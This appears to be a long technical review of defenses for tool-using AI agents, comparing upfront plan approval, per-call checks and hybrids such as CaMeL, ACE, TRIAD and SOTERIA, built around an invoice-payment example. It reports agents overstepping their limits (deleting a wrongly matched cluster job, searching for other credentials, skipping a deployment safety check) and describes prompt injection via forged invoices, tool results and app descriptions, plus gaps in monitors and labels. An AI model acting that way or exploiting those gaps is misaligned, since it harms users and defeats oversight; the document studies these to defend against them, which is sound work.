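Here the program starts at #1. One arrow leads to #2, which is a release, so the program stops following that path and leaves #3 unmarked. The other arrow leads directly to #4, which is an outlet, so the program rejects the plan. The original plan passes because it doesn't have the second arrow.

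Without the release label, the program would reject the original plan too. The receipt depends on the payment, the payment depends on the invoice, and the invoice comes from the mailbox, so both versions contain a path from the mailbox to the email.

The check uses only the labels and the arrows, not runtime values, so the verdict is the same whether the search would return one message or four hundred. This also means it depends entirely on the labels being correct. If somebody labels the mail search as harmless, the program has nowhere to start and passes the faulty plan. Applying a release label carelessly is just as dangerous, because an extraction tool that returned free text could pass on an entire message.

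Li, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *ACE*, built a fuller version of this check for assistants that use third-party apps. Their labels are sets of categories, such as financial, medical and personal. Each app has a clearance, which is the set of categories it may see. A call that passes the values *x*₁ to *xₙ* to an app is allowed only if:

```
label(x_1)  ∪  ...  ∪  label(x_n)   ⊆   clearance(app)
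```

The app's output then takes the app's full clearance as its label, because the app may have mixed in anything it was cleared to see. In one of the paper's examples, a plan loads the user's bank details and passes them to an email app cleared only for personal data. Bank details are financial data, so the check rejects the plan.

The check can also find leaks that a reader could easily miss. In another example, a loop sends the contents of a variable over the network and then loads bank details into that variable. The loop sends an empty string the first time it runs and the bank details the second time. The software finds the leak by repeating its analysis of the loop until the labels stop changing.

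Like the simple version, ACE requires users to label every source of information, including their own request, and will not detect a leak from a source they failed to label. Its rules also have no equivalent of the release label. In the invoice task, they would put the mailbox's label on the receipt, so the email app would need clearance for the whole mailbox just to send it. With that clearance, the faulty plan would also pass.

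The same method can check for untrusted data going into a sensitive call. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an Acme invoice in which an attacker has put a false payment account. The agent stores the details, and the next day the user asks the agent to pay. The paper's software labels data by trustworthiness as well as secrecy, and it rejects any plan in which less trusted data determines an action that requires more trusted data.

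This would block the forged invoice, which an ordinary reading of the plan cannot reveal. However, the software can't tell a forged invoice from a genuine one before the run, so it would reject the plan either way. Girrens and Wang tested the checks on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks that includes prompt injections. With the checks on, the attacks they tested never succeeded, but the agent's task success fell from 53.0% to 29.0%. They attribute most of the drop to legitimate tasks that depend on outside data.

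Some rules can't be checked in advance. Nikolaou and colleagues tried to restate 28 of CaMeL's security policies without runtime values, and they succeeded with 22. The other six depend on facts that the agent learns only during the run. The researchers also left most confidentiality rules to CaMeL, because who can read a calendar event or a shared file is often unknown until the agent opens it.

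They then ran both systems on 97 AgentDojo tasks without attacks. Both blocked the agent's plan in 17 of the tasks. CaMeLoT did so before any tool had run, which avoided a failed run, but the user still didn't get the task done.

### Why outside content cannot add a call

Completing a binding plan before any tool runs can help protect an agent from malicious instructions in tool results. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* gives the example of a tool result containing an instruction to send the user's chat history to an attacker. An interleaved loop reads the instruction before choosing its next call and may follow it. If the plan is already complete and binding, the instruction can't add a call, but the attacker can still corrupt the data that fills the plan's blanks.

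This control-flow integrity lasts only as long as untrusted content can't reach whatever chooses the tool calls. The guide describes two options that weaken it. In one, the executor is itself a ReAct agent that works out how to carry out each step. Because it reads tool results and chooses calls, instructions hidden in those results can affect what it does within a step. The guide recommends giving the executor only the tool that the current step needs, so an agent adding up a total has no access to email. During the email step, though, it could still send a message to the wrong person.

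The other option is replanning, which the guide recommends for runs that go wrong. The new plan is based on results that may include the attacker's text, so it isn't protected the way the first plan was. SPA avoids this by running its planner only once for each request. If the plan fails the check, the request fails, and SPA doesn't send the reason back to the planner.

*PlanGuard* (2026) provides part of the same protection for an agent that chooses its calls one at a time. A separate planner produces a set of reference calls from the user's instruction and the tool definitions, without seeing anything the agent retrieves. The software blocks any call to a tool that isn't in that set. If the tool matches but the arguments differ, a language model checks whether the call fits the user's intention. This avoids rejecting a call just because the agent wrote "lastweek" instead of "last_week",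 but the reference calls therefore do not strictly limit the arguments.

*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* also recommends human review at this point, in a design it calls Plan-Validate-Execute. An expert checks the whole sequence for logic, safety and fit with the goal, and the executor can't start until the expert approves. The guide proposes this for medicine, finance and industrial control. It argues that models write "convincingly wrong" plans, and that carefully supervising each step of a wrong plan won't prevent the wrong result. This assumes that the plan won't convince the expert too, which the design can't guarantee.

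### How ACE puts the argument into practice

Li and colleagues designed ACE (Abstract-Concrete-Execute) for a harder case, in which the attacker has written one of the installed apps. Planners usually read tool descriptions, which can also contain instructions. The researchers demonstrated this on IsolateGPT, an earlier defence that keeps apps separate. A user asked for the fare between two streets, and two ride apps could provide it. The planner followed an instruction in one app's description to leave out the other app.

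ACE handles a request in four stages.

1. **Abstract plan.** A language model reads the user's request and nothing else. It doesn't know which apps the user has installed, so it invents the ones it needs, each with a name, a description, and types for its inputs and output. To summarise a file, for example, it might invent a document loader and a text summariser. It then writes a program that uses them.
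2. **Concrete plan.** A second model looks for installed apps that can fill these roles. It compares one invented app with one installed app at a time, so an app's description can't affect how the model judges a competitor. If several apps fit, the software prefers a combination that needs fewer privileges, such as access to the network or to files.
3. **Policy check.** The software runs the information-flow check on the result and rejects any combination of apps that breaks the rules. If none passes, the request ends with an error.
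4. **Isolated execution.** Each app runs in its own container with only the data and privileges it needs. Apps can't contact each other directly, and a coordinating program checks the format of what they send and receive.

Li and colleagues tested ACE on InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 cases in which an app returns a malicious response designed to make the agent call an attacker's app. No attacker's app ran in any case, whichever models did the planning. This result was almost certain because ACE never puts an app's output into a model's prompt, but it usefully confirms that the implementation works. The test counts only calls to the attacker's apps, so it doesn't measure harm from false data in calls that the plan already contained.

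ACE completed the user's task in 75.2% of cases with its best pair of models, GPT-4o for the abstract plan and o3-mini for the matching. When one model did both jobs, the rate ranged from 47.2% for GPT-4o to 67.8% for Qwen 2.5-72B. These models are now old, and newer ones would probably do better.

Most of the failures with the best pair happened at the matching stage, which found the right app in 82.1% of cases. In one failure, a user wrote "Find my future flight." The planner invented an app for finding new flights, but the user had an app for looking up existing reservations, and the matching model classified the two as different. A planner that had seen the list of apps would probably have interpreted the request correctly. ACE withholds that list from the planner to keep malicious descriptions out of the plan.

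These success rates may also overstate how useful designs of this type are. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 78 papers and found that existing benchmarks consist mainly of tasks that the user's prompt specifies completely. Real agents often have to act on what they find, for instance by following the instructions in a configuration file. A defence that blocks such content can score well on the benchmarks but be of little use for these tasks.

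### Checking a plan that the agent can ignore

In SOTERIA's normal mode, software checks the plan but does not enforce it. The agent receives the verified plan as a flowchart of the remaining steps but can still call any tool. A separate monitor checks each call against the rules just before it runs. He et al. added these parts one at a time and counted how often the agent broke a rule on 50 airline customer-service tasks.

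| Configuration | Violations, GPT-5.4-mini | Violations, Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Plan with no verification | 13 | 27 |
| Verified plan | 10 | 24 |
| Verified plan built from ready-made parts | 12 | 22 |
| The same, with the monitor | 0 | 0 |

Verification alone prevented only a few violations. Some of the remaining violations may have come from plans that had not passed every check within the permitted number of attempts, which the system used anyway. But many probably occurred because the agent departed from its plan. In a related test with GPT-5.4-mini, 65 of 68 plans built from ready-made parts passed every check, yet the table shows 12 violations for that configuration.

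The zeros in the last row need careful interpretation. A working monitor should always score zero, because it blocks any call that breaks a rule and the researchers counted violations of those same rules. They had also corrected some wrongly written rules and added missing ones while auditing the results. Writing the rules took them a few hours for each set of tasks.

The verified plan was still useful as guidance. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 88% of the airline tasks without a violation under SOTERIA, compared with 56% under the best other method, which had no verified plan. But the software has to enforce the plan to guarantee that the agent does only what the reviewer approved. SOTERIA has a strict mode that permits only the steps in the plan.

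### Plan approval in products

Several products ask the user to approve a plan, but approval mostly just lets the agent begin. When Google introduced Deep Research in its Gemini assistant in December 2024, the assistant showed a research plan that the user could revise or approve. It then searched the web and chose further searches based on what it had learned. The approved plan set the topics but left the queries and websites open. The risk of this is modest for a tool that mainly reads public pages and writes a report.

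Coding agents can do more damage. Anthropic's Claude Code has a plan mode, in which the model studies the code and proposes changes without making them. Once the user approves the plan, the agent returns to its normal loop, and the user can confirm each edit or let the agent edit files without asking. The plan stays in the model's context as advice, but it doesn't limit the agent to the files or commands it mentions, so firm limits have to come from the permission settings.

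The security argument doesn't apply to plan mode either. The model reads the code before it writes the plan, and a codebase can include files from strangers, so hidden instructions in those files could influence the plan. The user can still look for a missing backup or an unnecessary step, but can't assume the plan is free of outside influence.

Microsoft's Magentic-UI also makes the user accept a plan before work starts, but the plan is in plain language and the agent can depart from it after approval. For the Acme payment, the owner could see the account number only in the separate approval request that Magentic-UI makes before a high-stakes action.

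## The case for deciding and checking each step as results arrive

When the owner of the firm reviews the Acme plan, the account number is still blank because the agent hasn't read the invoice. Many of the facts that make a call harmful are still missing then. The case for step-by-step review is that a plan written without those facts is a guess, so approving it gives little protection. On this view, the agent should choose each call after reading the results so far, and a person or a program should inspect the call, with its actual arguments, just before it runs.

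Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes two actions by the company's coding agent whose risk depends on the circumstances. The command "git reset --hard" could destroy a day's work if the programmer has changes not yet saved to the project's history, but it may do no harm otherwise. Anthropic's automatic check therefore inspects the state of the files before the command is allowed or blocked. It also looks up whether an upload's destination is public or private, because an upload that is routine to a private destination can be a leak to a public one. Somebody reading either command in a plan might not know which case applied.

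### The vase and the safe

Xu and colleagues acknowledge this limit of ReWOO, using a task from the household game ALFWorld. The agent is in a room and has to "put some vase in safe". It gets a list of 27 pieces of furniture and containers, including twelve shelves, five drawers, four cabinets and the safe, but the list doesn't show where a vase is.

An interleaved agent can search one place at a time and stop when it finds a vase, but ReWOO's Planner has to list every place a vase might be in advance. As Xu and colleagues point out, its plan is therefore always as long as the interleaved agent's worst case, which is 26 searches if the safe is left out. An interleaved agent searching in random order for a single vase would need 13.5 on average, and one that tried the most likely places first would probably need fewer.

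The long plan wouldn't help a reviewer much either. After the 26 searches, it would need a call to a model to work out which search had found the vase, then a call to pick up the vase from a location still left blank in the plan. A plan to find and delete a customer's record in one of 26 databases would have the same structure, and the reviewer would have to approve the deletion without knowing its target.

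A developer can reduce the problem by letting the agent gather information before it plans, as in Claude Code's plan mode, but this gives up some protection against prompt injection.

### Five ways a run departs from what the reviewer saw

Even if the owner approved the four calls in the Acme plan, the run can differ in five ways from what the owner expected.

**A placeholder can receive an unexpected value.** If an invoice lists a new bank account, perhaps because the invoice is forged, the agent pays into that account using exactly the calls the owner approved. A per-call check that detected the new account could hold the payment until the owner had phoned the supplier.

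**The run takes one of several branches.** Suppose that, under the plan, the agent pays an invoice if it matches a purchase order and asks the owner otherwise. The owner approves both branches, but a message from outside the firm determines which one the agent takes. The agent would pay a forged invoice that quoted a real order number. A plan with ten independent yes-or-no branches has 1,024 possible routes, too many for a person to examine, though a model checker can. A per-call reviewer sees only the route the agent takes.

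**A failed or ambiguous result forces replanning.** The mail search returns two invoices, one headed "corrected". If the agent writes a new plan, the owner hasn't seen it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes similar incidents inside the company. When a user asked an agent to cancel "my job", it searched a computing cluster, picked the job with the closest name and tried to delete it. Another agent met a login error and began searching for other credentials. A third retried a failed deployment with a setting that skipped the safety check.

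In each case, the agent chose the dangerous call in response to a result, so a reviewer would probably not have found it in an initial plan. A binding plan that omitted the call would still have blocked it, although the task might have gone unfinished. The incidents are therefore evidence against relying on approval of a plan that the agent can rewrite or ignore, but they don't show that binding plans are unsafe.

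**Sometimes a step is itself a model or an agent.** If a language model extracts the payment amount from an invoice that shows both a total and a smaller balance due, the model chooses which amount the firm pays. Anthropic explains that its usual check can miss problems when a step goes to a second agent, because the main agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message there and the work appears to have the user's authority. The company's software therefore also checks the instruction at the hand-over and reviews the second agent's actions before its results go back. That review can only add a warning, because the calls have already run.

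**Conditions can change between approval and action.** The owner approves the plan on Friday, the bookkeeper pays the invoice by hand on Saturday, and the agent pays it again on Monday. Every value in the agent's call is correct. A per-call check could find the earlier payment if it consulted the bank's records just before the call. Anthropic's check on the state of the files uses the same principle. Such a check shortens the gap, but something could still change in the last few seconds.

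### Why longer tasks are harder to plan in advance

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures an agent's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert time, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. In May 2026, METR added a notice to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. It published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. The best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news report that relies partly on another outlet.

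These figures describe human working time, and METR notes that agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. But some runs last for hours. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, a customer describes an agent that worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m.

Some long tasks are easy to plan. A planner could list a thousand payments to known suppliers if it had the details. METR doesn't count such work as a long task, and would treat a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical task of several hours is debugging a complex system, "where each fix reveals new problems". A planner can't list the calls for the third fix until it has seen what is still broken after the first two. The argument from length is therefore strong for debugging and research but weak for repetitive office work. METR's tasks come mainly from software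 engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

Length also makes it harder for a person to approve every call. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), which introduced the company's automatic check in March, explained that users who had to approve each file change and command couldn't start a large task and walk away. Many people now supervise several agents at once. More than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four at a time by mid-October, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

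### Harm spread over several calls

One objection to per-call checks is that several calls that look harmless individually can cause harm together. Suppose the firm requires the owner's approval for any payment above 1,000 euros. An agent could pay the 1,840 euros in two instalments of 920, and each would pass a check of the amount alone.

The usual reply is to give the check a record of the run. Anthropic's check receives all the user's messages and the agent's earlier tool calls. If the agent writes a script to a file and later runs it, the check evaluates the contents of the script. It also treats a chain of commands as a single action. A check like this could stop the second instalment, but only after the first had been sent.

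A record of past calls doesn't help with faults visible only in the whole plan, such as the one that made the airline passenger lose her booking.

### Approval by habit

People who have to approve many calls may stop reading them. Anthropic reported in an engineering post that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and in August it put the figure at 97%. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But about 62% of users had also reduced the number of prompts, either by turning off permission checks or by clicking "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

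Anthropic's experiment gives more direct evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

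The company published these results to support making the automatic check its default. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, not on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. This could explain some of the low overall rate, but it doesn't easily explain why testers did worse after more prompts.

Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that people pay more attention to plans than to individual requests, which supports upfront review. However, a user may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the figure doesn't show how often users notice a dangerous step.

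### Checkpoints spaced through the run

A person can check an agent's work at selected points instead of after every call or only at the end. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to decide when the agent should pause. The researchers first watched eight people use three commercial or publicly available agents on tasks such as booking travel and processing invoices. Seven disliked having to wait until the end to check the work, but one participant said "I'd rather do it myself" if every step needed checking.

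The most common error was a mismatch between the agent's description of a step and what it had done. In one travel task, the activity list showed a click on July 4th, but the screenshot showed July 9th. A reviewer who read only the descriptions would have missed this.

When participants found a wrong result, they usually looked back through the steps for the first error, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while the agent redid the work from there. Zhou and colleagues turned this pattern into a formula for the expected time. Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step *i*, and the next check comes after step *j*. Then:

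```
T[i,j] =  confirm(j)
        + P(steps i+1 to j are all correct) x V(j)
        + sum for m = i+1 to j of
            P(first error is at step m)
            x [ diagnose(i+1 to m) + correct(m) + redo(m to j) + V(m-1) ]
```

Here *V*(*k*) is the shortest expected time for the rest of the task once the user has confirmed step *k*. The other named terms are the times needed for each activity. If step *k* succeeds with probability *p*ₖ, the probability that all the steps are correct is the product of their probabilities. The probability that the first error is at step *m* is the product for the steps before it, multiplied by 1 − *p*ₘ. The software works backwards from the end of the task and chooses the next checkpoint that gives the lowest expected time.

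The formula puts checks closer together where errors are likely. In the paper's five-step example, the first two steps succeed 70% of the time and the others 85% or 90%. Once the user has confirmed the first step, the software schedules checks after steps two, three and five.

Zhou and colleagues then tested the method on 48 people from a university community, who supervised simulated agents that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. The tasks had 8 to 16 steps, and the success rates assumed for each step gave an agent about a one-in-three chance of finishing without an error. Each person did each type of task twice, once with spaced checkpoints and once with a single check at the end. The researchers placed an error at the same point in both versions. Each participant also had one trial without an error.

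Compared with a single final check, spaced checkpoints cut the average time by 13.5%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them. The saving was about 29% for early errors and 2% for errors in the middle, but late errors took 4.5% longer to deal with.

One of the planted errors shows why review during the run can be necessary. The shopping agent failed to replace an out-of-stock item, and a reviewer of the initial plan could not have known that the item would be unavailable. But the large saving for early errors also supports some review before the run. Zhou and colleagues suggest that early errors often come from poorly communicated goals and propose that agents show users a structured plan before starting.

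The study has three important limits as evidence for step-by-step review:

- It compared spaced checkpoints only with a single check at the end. It didn't test approval of every call or of a complete plan.
- The formula minimises time and takes no account of harm. A schedule based on it might let an agent make a payment without a pause. Zhou and colleagues suggest compulsory checks for high-stakes actions.
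- The formula assumes that a user who checks a step will judge it correctly. In the initial study, participants failed to identify an existing error in 5 of 40 trials, and Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands.

### Automatic checks that let the agent try again

A program doesn't get tired, so it can check every call. Anthropic's automatic check uses a language model in two stages. A quick filter, tuned to block uncertain calls, examines each call that the permission rules haven't already allowed. If the filter flags a call, the model examines it again with more careful reasoning. In Anthropic's tests, the full system wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses the company examined, the model identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user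 had agreed to.

When the check blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to continue. A wrong refusal then does less harm, because the agent can often finish the task another way. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the software stops the agent and asks the user.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, developed this kind of feedback further in a system called TRIAD. The "action plan" in the title is the agent's proposal for its next step, so TRIAD is a per-call check and doesn't review a whole tool plan. Before each call, a guard model reads the user's request, the run so far and the proposed call. It then writes feedback and gives one of three verdicts:

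1. **Proceed.** The call runs.
2. **Update.** The software gives the feedback to the agent, which revises the call. The guard then checks the new version. This can happen up to three times before the run ends.
3. **Refuse.** The agent explains why it won't do the task, and the run ends.

Suppose the Acme invoice contains a hidden instruction to forward the firm's mailbox to a stranger. A guard that stopped the whole run would protect the mailbox but leave the invoice unpaid. If the guard instead returns an "update" verdict, the agent can drop the forwarding call and still pay the invoice.

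The researchers trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, as the guard on examples that GPT-5.4 had annotated. They tested it on a benchmark that combines 51 ordinary tasks with 40 malicious instructions. The table shows average results for four agents, built on Qwen3-32B, Kimi-2.5, Gemini-2.5-Pro and GPT-5.1. The attacker's text appeared either in a tool result or in the user's own request. Sun and colleagues call the second case a stress test, because real attackers rarely have access to the user's request.

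| Set-up | Attack in a tool result: attack success | Attack in a tool result: task success | Attack in the request: attack success | Attack in the request: task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct with no guard | 68.95% | 41.53% | 79.94% | 15.38% |
| TRIAD with an untrained guard | 5.40% | 26.53% | 5.56% | 26.30% |
| TRIAD with the trained guard | 7.80% | 72.68% | 13.04% | 64.52% |

Across both types of attack, the trained guard reduced attack success from 74.45% to 10.42% and raised task success from 28.45% to 68.60%. The untrained guard stopped a few more attacks, but the agents then refused more than half the tasks. Training made the guard better at separating the user's task from the attack.

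The averages also depend on which agents the researchers tested. When tool results contained attacks, TRIAD raised Qwen3-32B's task success from 1.57% to 61.59%. It raised GPT-5.1's task success only from 70.42% to 72.75%, though it cut attack success from 27.43% to 11.37%. Some newer models resist these attacks well without a guard. In a test Anthropic commissioned from another company, hidden instructions succeeded 0.09% of the time against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks turned off, and 19.03% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access.

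Repeated revision was rarely necessary. In Sun and colleagues' tests, 93.4% of "update" verdicts led to a final decision after one more revision, and 2.5% reached the limit. The guard still delays every call, and the tests covered only a few kinds of attack.

TRIAD's guard reads tool results, so it could detect that two Acme invoices give different bank accounts, but an attacker's text in those invoices could also influence it. Anthropic removes tool results from its check's input to keep such text out. A check of that kind would read the payment and the owner's request but not the invoice. It could catch a changed account only if the firm supplied the correct one from a source the attacker can't edit, such as the firm's supplier register.

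## The case for approving the plan and limiting departures from it

The owner who approves the Acme plan probably doesn't mind whether the agent searches the mail once or twice, but does mind which account receives the money. On a middle view between upfront and step-by-step review, the owner should therefore approve a set of permitted runs, and software should keep the agent within that set. Before the run, the owner decides which calls the agent may make, what limits apply to their arguments, and where data may go. A program then checks each call against those decisions. The agent returns to the owner only when it needs to do something they don't allow.

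### How CaMeL works

The best-known system of this kind is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in the Google DeepMind paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It builds on a 2023 proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to divide an agent between two models, so that the one with tools never reads untrusted content and the one that reads it has no tools. Willison explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) that his proposal had a flaw, because an attacker could still trick the reading model into returning the wrong email address, and the agent would send the user's document there.

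CaMeL keeps the two models and adds an interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs the plan and tracks its data. In CaMeL's style, the Acme plan would look roughly like this:

```
invoice = search_mail("Acme invoice, this month")
details = ask_quarantined_model("amount and bank account", invoice)
receipt = pay(amount = details.amount, account = details.account)
send_email(to = ACCOUNTANT, attach = receipt)
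```

A run has five stages.

1. The planner model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes the program in a restricted form of Python. It never sees what the tools return.
2. The interpreter runs the program one line at a time.
3. When the program needs a value from free text, such as the amount on an invoice, the interpreter sends the text to the quarantined model. This model has no tools and returns the value in a fixed format.
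4. The interpreter attaches tags to every value, recording where it came from and who may read it. Anything derived from an untrusted value is also untrusted.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies a policy to the arguments and their tags. It then runs the call, refuses it or asks the user.

A policy for the payment tool might allow payments to accounts that the firm has already registered and require the owner's approval for any other. The interpreter would have a record that the account in the Acme program came from an email, so a forged invoice with a new account would trigger a request for approval instead of a payment. The user supplied the accountant's address, so the email could go out without approval. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical treatment of agents like these, works through a similar program, in which a recipient's address extracted from an email still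 carries its untrusted label when it reaches the policy check.

ACE checks its labels before the run, whereas CaMeL does so at each call, when the actual values exist.

### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on an adapted version of AgentDojo in which a main agent hands parts of each task to specialised agents. They ran 949 attack cases on each of five models, with and without CaMeL in every agent.

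| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | Attack success with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% |

Almost all of the improvement comes from two older models. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without help, though Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks adapted to their target might succeed. Even for such a model, CaMeL has the advantage of not depending on the model to recognise an attack.

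The researchers switched CaMeL's policies off for these tests, so the figures measure what the fixed program achieves alone. Switching the policies on can reduce the number of tasks completed. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) reports a separate test on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, which involve workplace messages and web pages. With no attack, four recent models under CaMeL completed 4 to 6 of the 21 tasks with policies on and 13 to 17 with policies off. The paper's own system, ELBA, completed 8 to 10 with policies and 14 to 18 without. Slack is only one of AgentDojo's four groups of tasks, so the loss could be smaller in the others.

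Even without policies, CaMeL causes some tasks to fail. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that it lowered success by an average of 21.6 percentage points, or 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Most failures happened because the planner had committed to a program before seeing any data. In some of them, an agent couldn't find records for the requested machine or dates and returned records for similar ones. The main agent's program then used those records without checking that they matched the request. An Acme program could similarly pay last month's invoice if the search returned it and no line checked the date.

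### What a fixed program leaves open

CaMeL provides control-flow integrity, but untrusted data can still affect the values in a tool call and determine which of the plan's branches runs. Policies restrict those values only where someone has written suitable rules.

*AgentArmor* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) objects that systems which separate planning from execution "lack control over how data dependencies evolve throughout execution". This is a fair criticism of a bare binding plan like the original Acme one. It applies much less to CaMeL, whose interpreter tracks these dependencies and which *AgentArmor* discusses under a different heading. *AgentArmor* also objects that an agent with a fixed plan can't carry out a request such as "do what this email asks", because the necessary calls are in the email. This objection does apply to CaMeL.

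AgentArmor lets the agent choose its calls during the run. It builds a graph of the dependencies as they arise and checks each call against the graph. Wang and colleagues report that this reduced attack success on AgentDojo to 3% and lowered task success by only about 1%. But the agent's model reads the tool results before choosing a call, so the software has to infer which text influenced the choice, whereas CaMeL's interpreter can record most dependencies directly.

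CaMeL's labels miss some effects of untrusted data. Suppose the Acme program begins by setting "ask the owner" to "no", and changes it to "yes" if the invoice looks unusual. If a forged invoice looks normal, the value stays "no" and keeps its trusted label, although it depends on what the forger wrote. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that their extension of CaMeL has the same fault, which *The LLMbda Calculus* had identified. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists three other weaknesses: CaMeL trusts the user's initial prompt, an attacker may manipulate its output, and information can leak through side channels, such as the timing of a call.

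The protection also fails when one CaMeL agent gives instructions to another. For example, the invoice agent might summarise a message and include the summary in its request to a separate email agent. The email agent treats the whole request as its user's words, so its planner reads text that an outsider may have written. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that every attack that succeeded against CaMeL in their tests had passed from one agent to another in this way. Their fix, multi-CaMeL, sends the instruction and the untrusted data separately, and the receiving planner sees only the instruction. With this change, no attack in the benchmark succeeded. On AssetOpsBench, it lowered task success by a further 3.2 points on average.

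### Comparison with an agent that ignores injections

It is hard to define what a system like CaMeL should guarantee, because useful agents disclose private data on purpose. A rule that nothing sent to an outsider may depend on the user's data would prevent a calendar assistant from answering a meeting request. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, instead compares the agent with an imaginary reference agent. The reference agent runs the same plan under the same runtime monitor, but its model never obeys instructions in untrusted content. The agent is relatively secure if:

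```
leaks(agent)  ⊆  leaks(reference agent)
```

A leak here is a pair of possible values of the user's private data that an attacker can tell apart from what the agent does. If a user lets the assistant send her calendar to anybody who requests a meeting, a hidden instruction to send the calendar adds no leak, because the attacker could have got it by requesting a meeting. A hidden instruction to send a password reset code would add a leak, because no request would make the reference agent send the code.

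Dongol proved or refuted this property for 25 small example agents, using software that checks mathematical proofs. Two of the examples show why the wording of an approval matters. If the user approves the next email, whatever it contains, an injected call can use that approval to send private data, and the email the user wanted is then blocked. If the user approves an exact recipient and text, the injected call can only send that email. An attacker who can observe the timing might still learn something, because the email could leave earlier than planned.

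Another result is that, under the paper's assumptions, any plan is relatively secure if, before the agent first reads untrusted content, the monitor permanently removes every tool that an injection could use. One assumption is that each injection produces a single call. In the Acme task, the monitor would have to remove the payment tool before the agent reads the invoice, so the agent could never pay. Dongol points out that a monitor that refuses every call is also relatively secure, so developers have to test separately whether the agent completes its tasks.

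The definition covers only leaks of private information, so an agent could be relatively secure and still lose the firm's money by paying the wrong account.

### Permission for each part of an action

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, covers actions of this kind. In his system, called CXI, a call can run only if the software has three permissions for it:

- **The fields.** Each sensitive argument needs a source with authority over that argument. A log file may supply the path of a broken file but can't supply the value "approved" for an approval field.
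- **The effect.** If the call contains something another system will act on, such as a code change or a database command, the permission has to cover what that content will do.
- **The invocation.** The call needs permission to happen at all, at this point and this number of times.

The software first writes a standard description of the action and ties all three permissions to it, so the agent can't combine a permission for one action with a permission for another. It also uses up the invocation permission before the call runs, so a repeated payment with the same amount and account needs new permission.

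Santos-Grueiro tested CXI on 400 coding tasks and found no call that had run without its permissions. The agent completed 231 of the tasks (58%) safely. The result depends on correct policies and validators, because the software can confirm that a change is the authorised one but not that it is a good one.

### A rule for revised plans

These systems suggest how an agent could replan without asking for approval every time. The rule below is an illustration and doesn't come from any of the papers: *a revised plan may run without new review only if every call, argument limit and data flow in it falls within what the reviewer approved.*

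Suppose the owner approved the following for the Acme task:

```
Calls and limits
  search_mail   messages from Acme, this month             up to 3 times
  extract       amount and bank account only               up to 3 times
  pay           Acme's account in the supplier register,
                up to 2,000 euros                          once
  send_email    the accountant's fixed address             once

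Data flows
  search_mail  -->  extract
  extract      -->  amount of the payment
  pay          -->  receipt attached to the email
```

The agent now takes the account from the firm's register and only the amount from the invoice. The table shows how the rule applies to several revisions.

| Revision | New review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the mail search after a timeout | No | It is within the three permitted searches |
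| Repeat the payment after a timeout | Yes | The owner approved one payment, and the bank may have completed it |
| Search this month's Acme mail for a corrected invoice | No | The scope and the data flow are the same |
| Search the whole mailbox for a corrected invoice | Yes | The search goes beyond Acme's messages |
| Pay 1,910 euros instead of 1,840 | No | The amount is below the limit |
| Pay 2,300 euros | Yes | The amount is above the limit |
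| Pay into a new account shown on the invoice | Yes | The account isn't in the register, and the invoice would now supply the payee |

The software has to count the calls the agent has already made. Otherwise, an agent that had paid the invoice could write a new plan with "one payment" in it and pay again. The software also has to apply the limits again just before each call, because the revised plan may still contain blanks. If the bank can recognise and ignore a duplicate request, the owner could safely let the agent retry the payment too.

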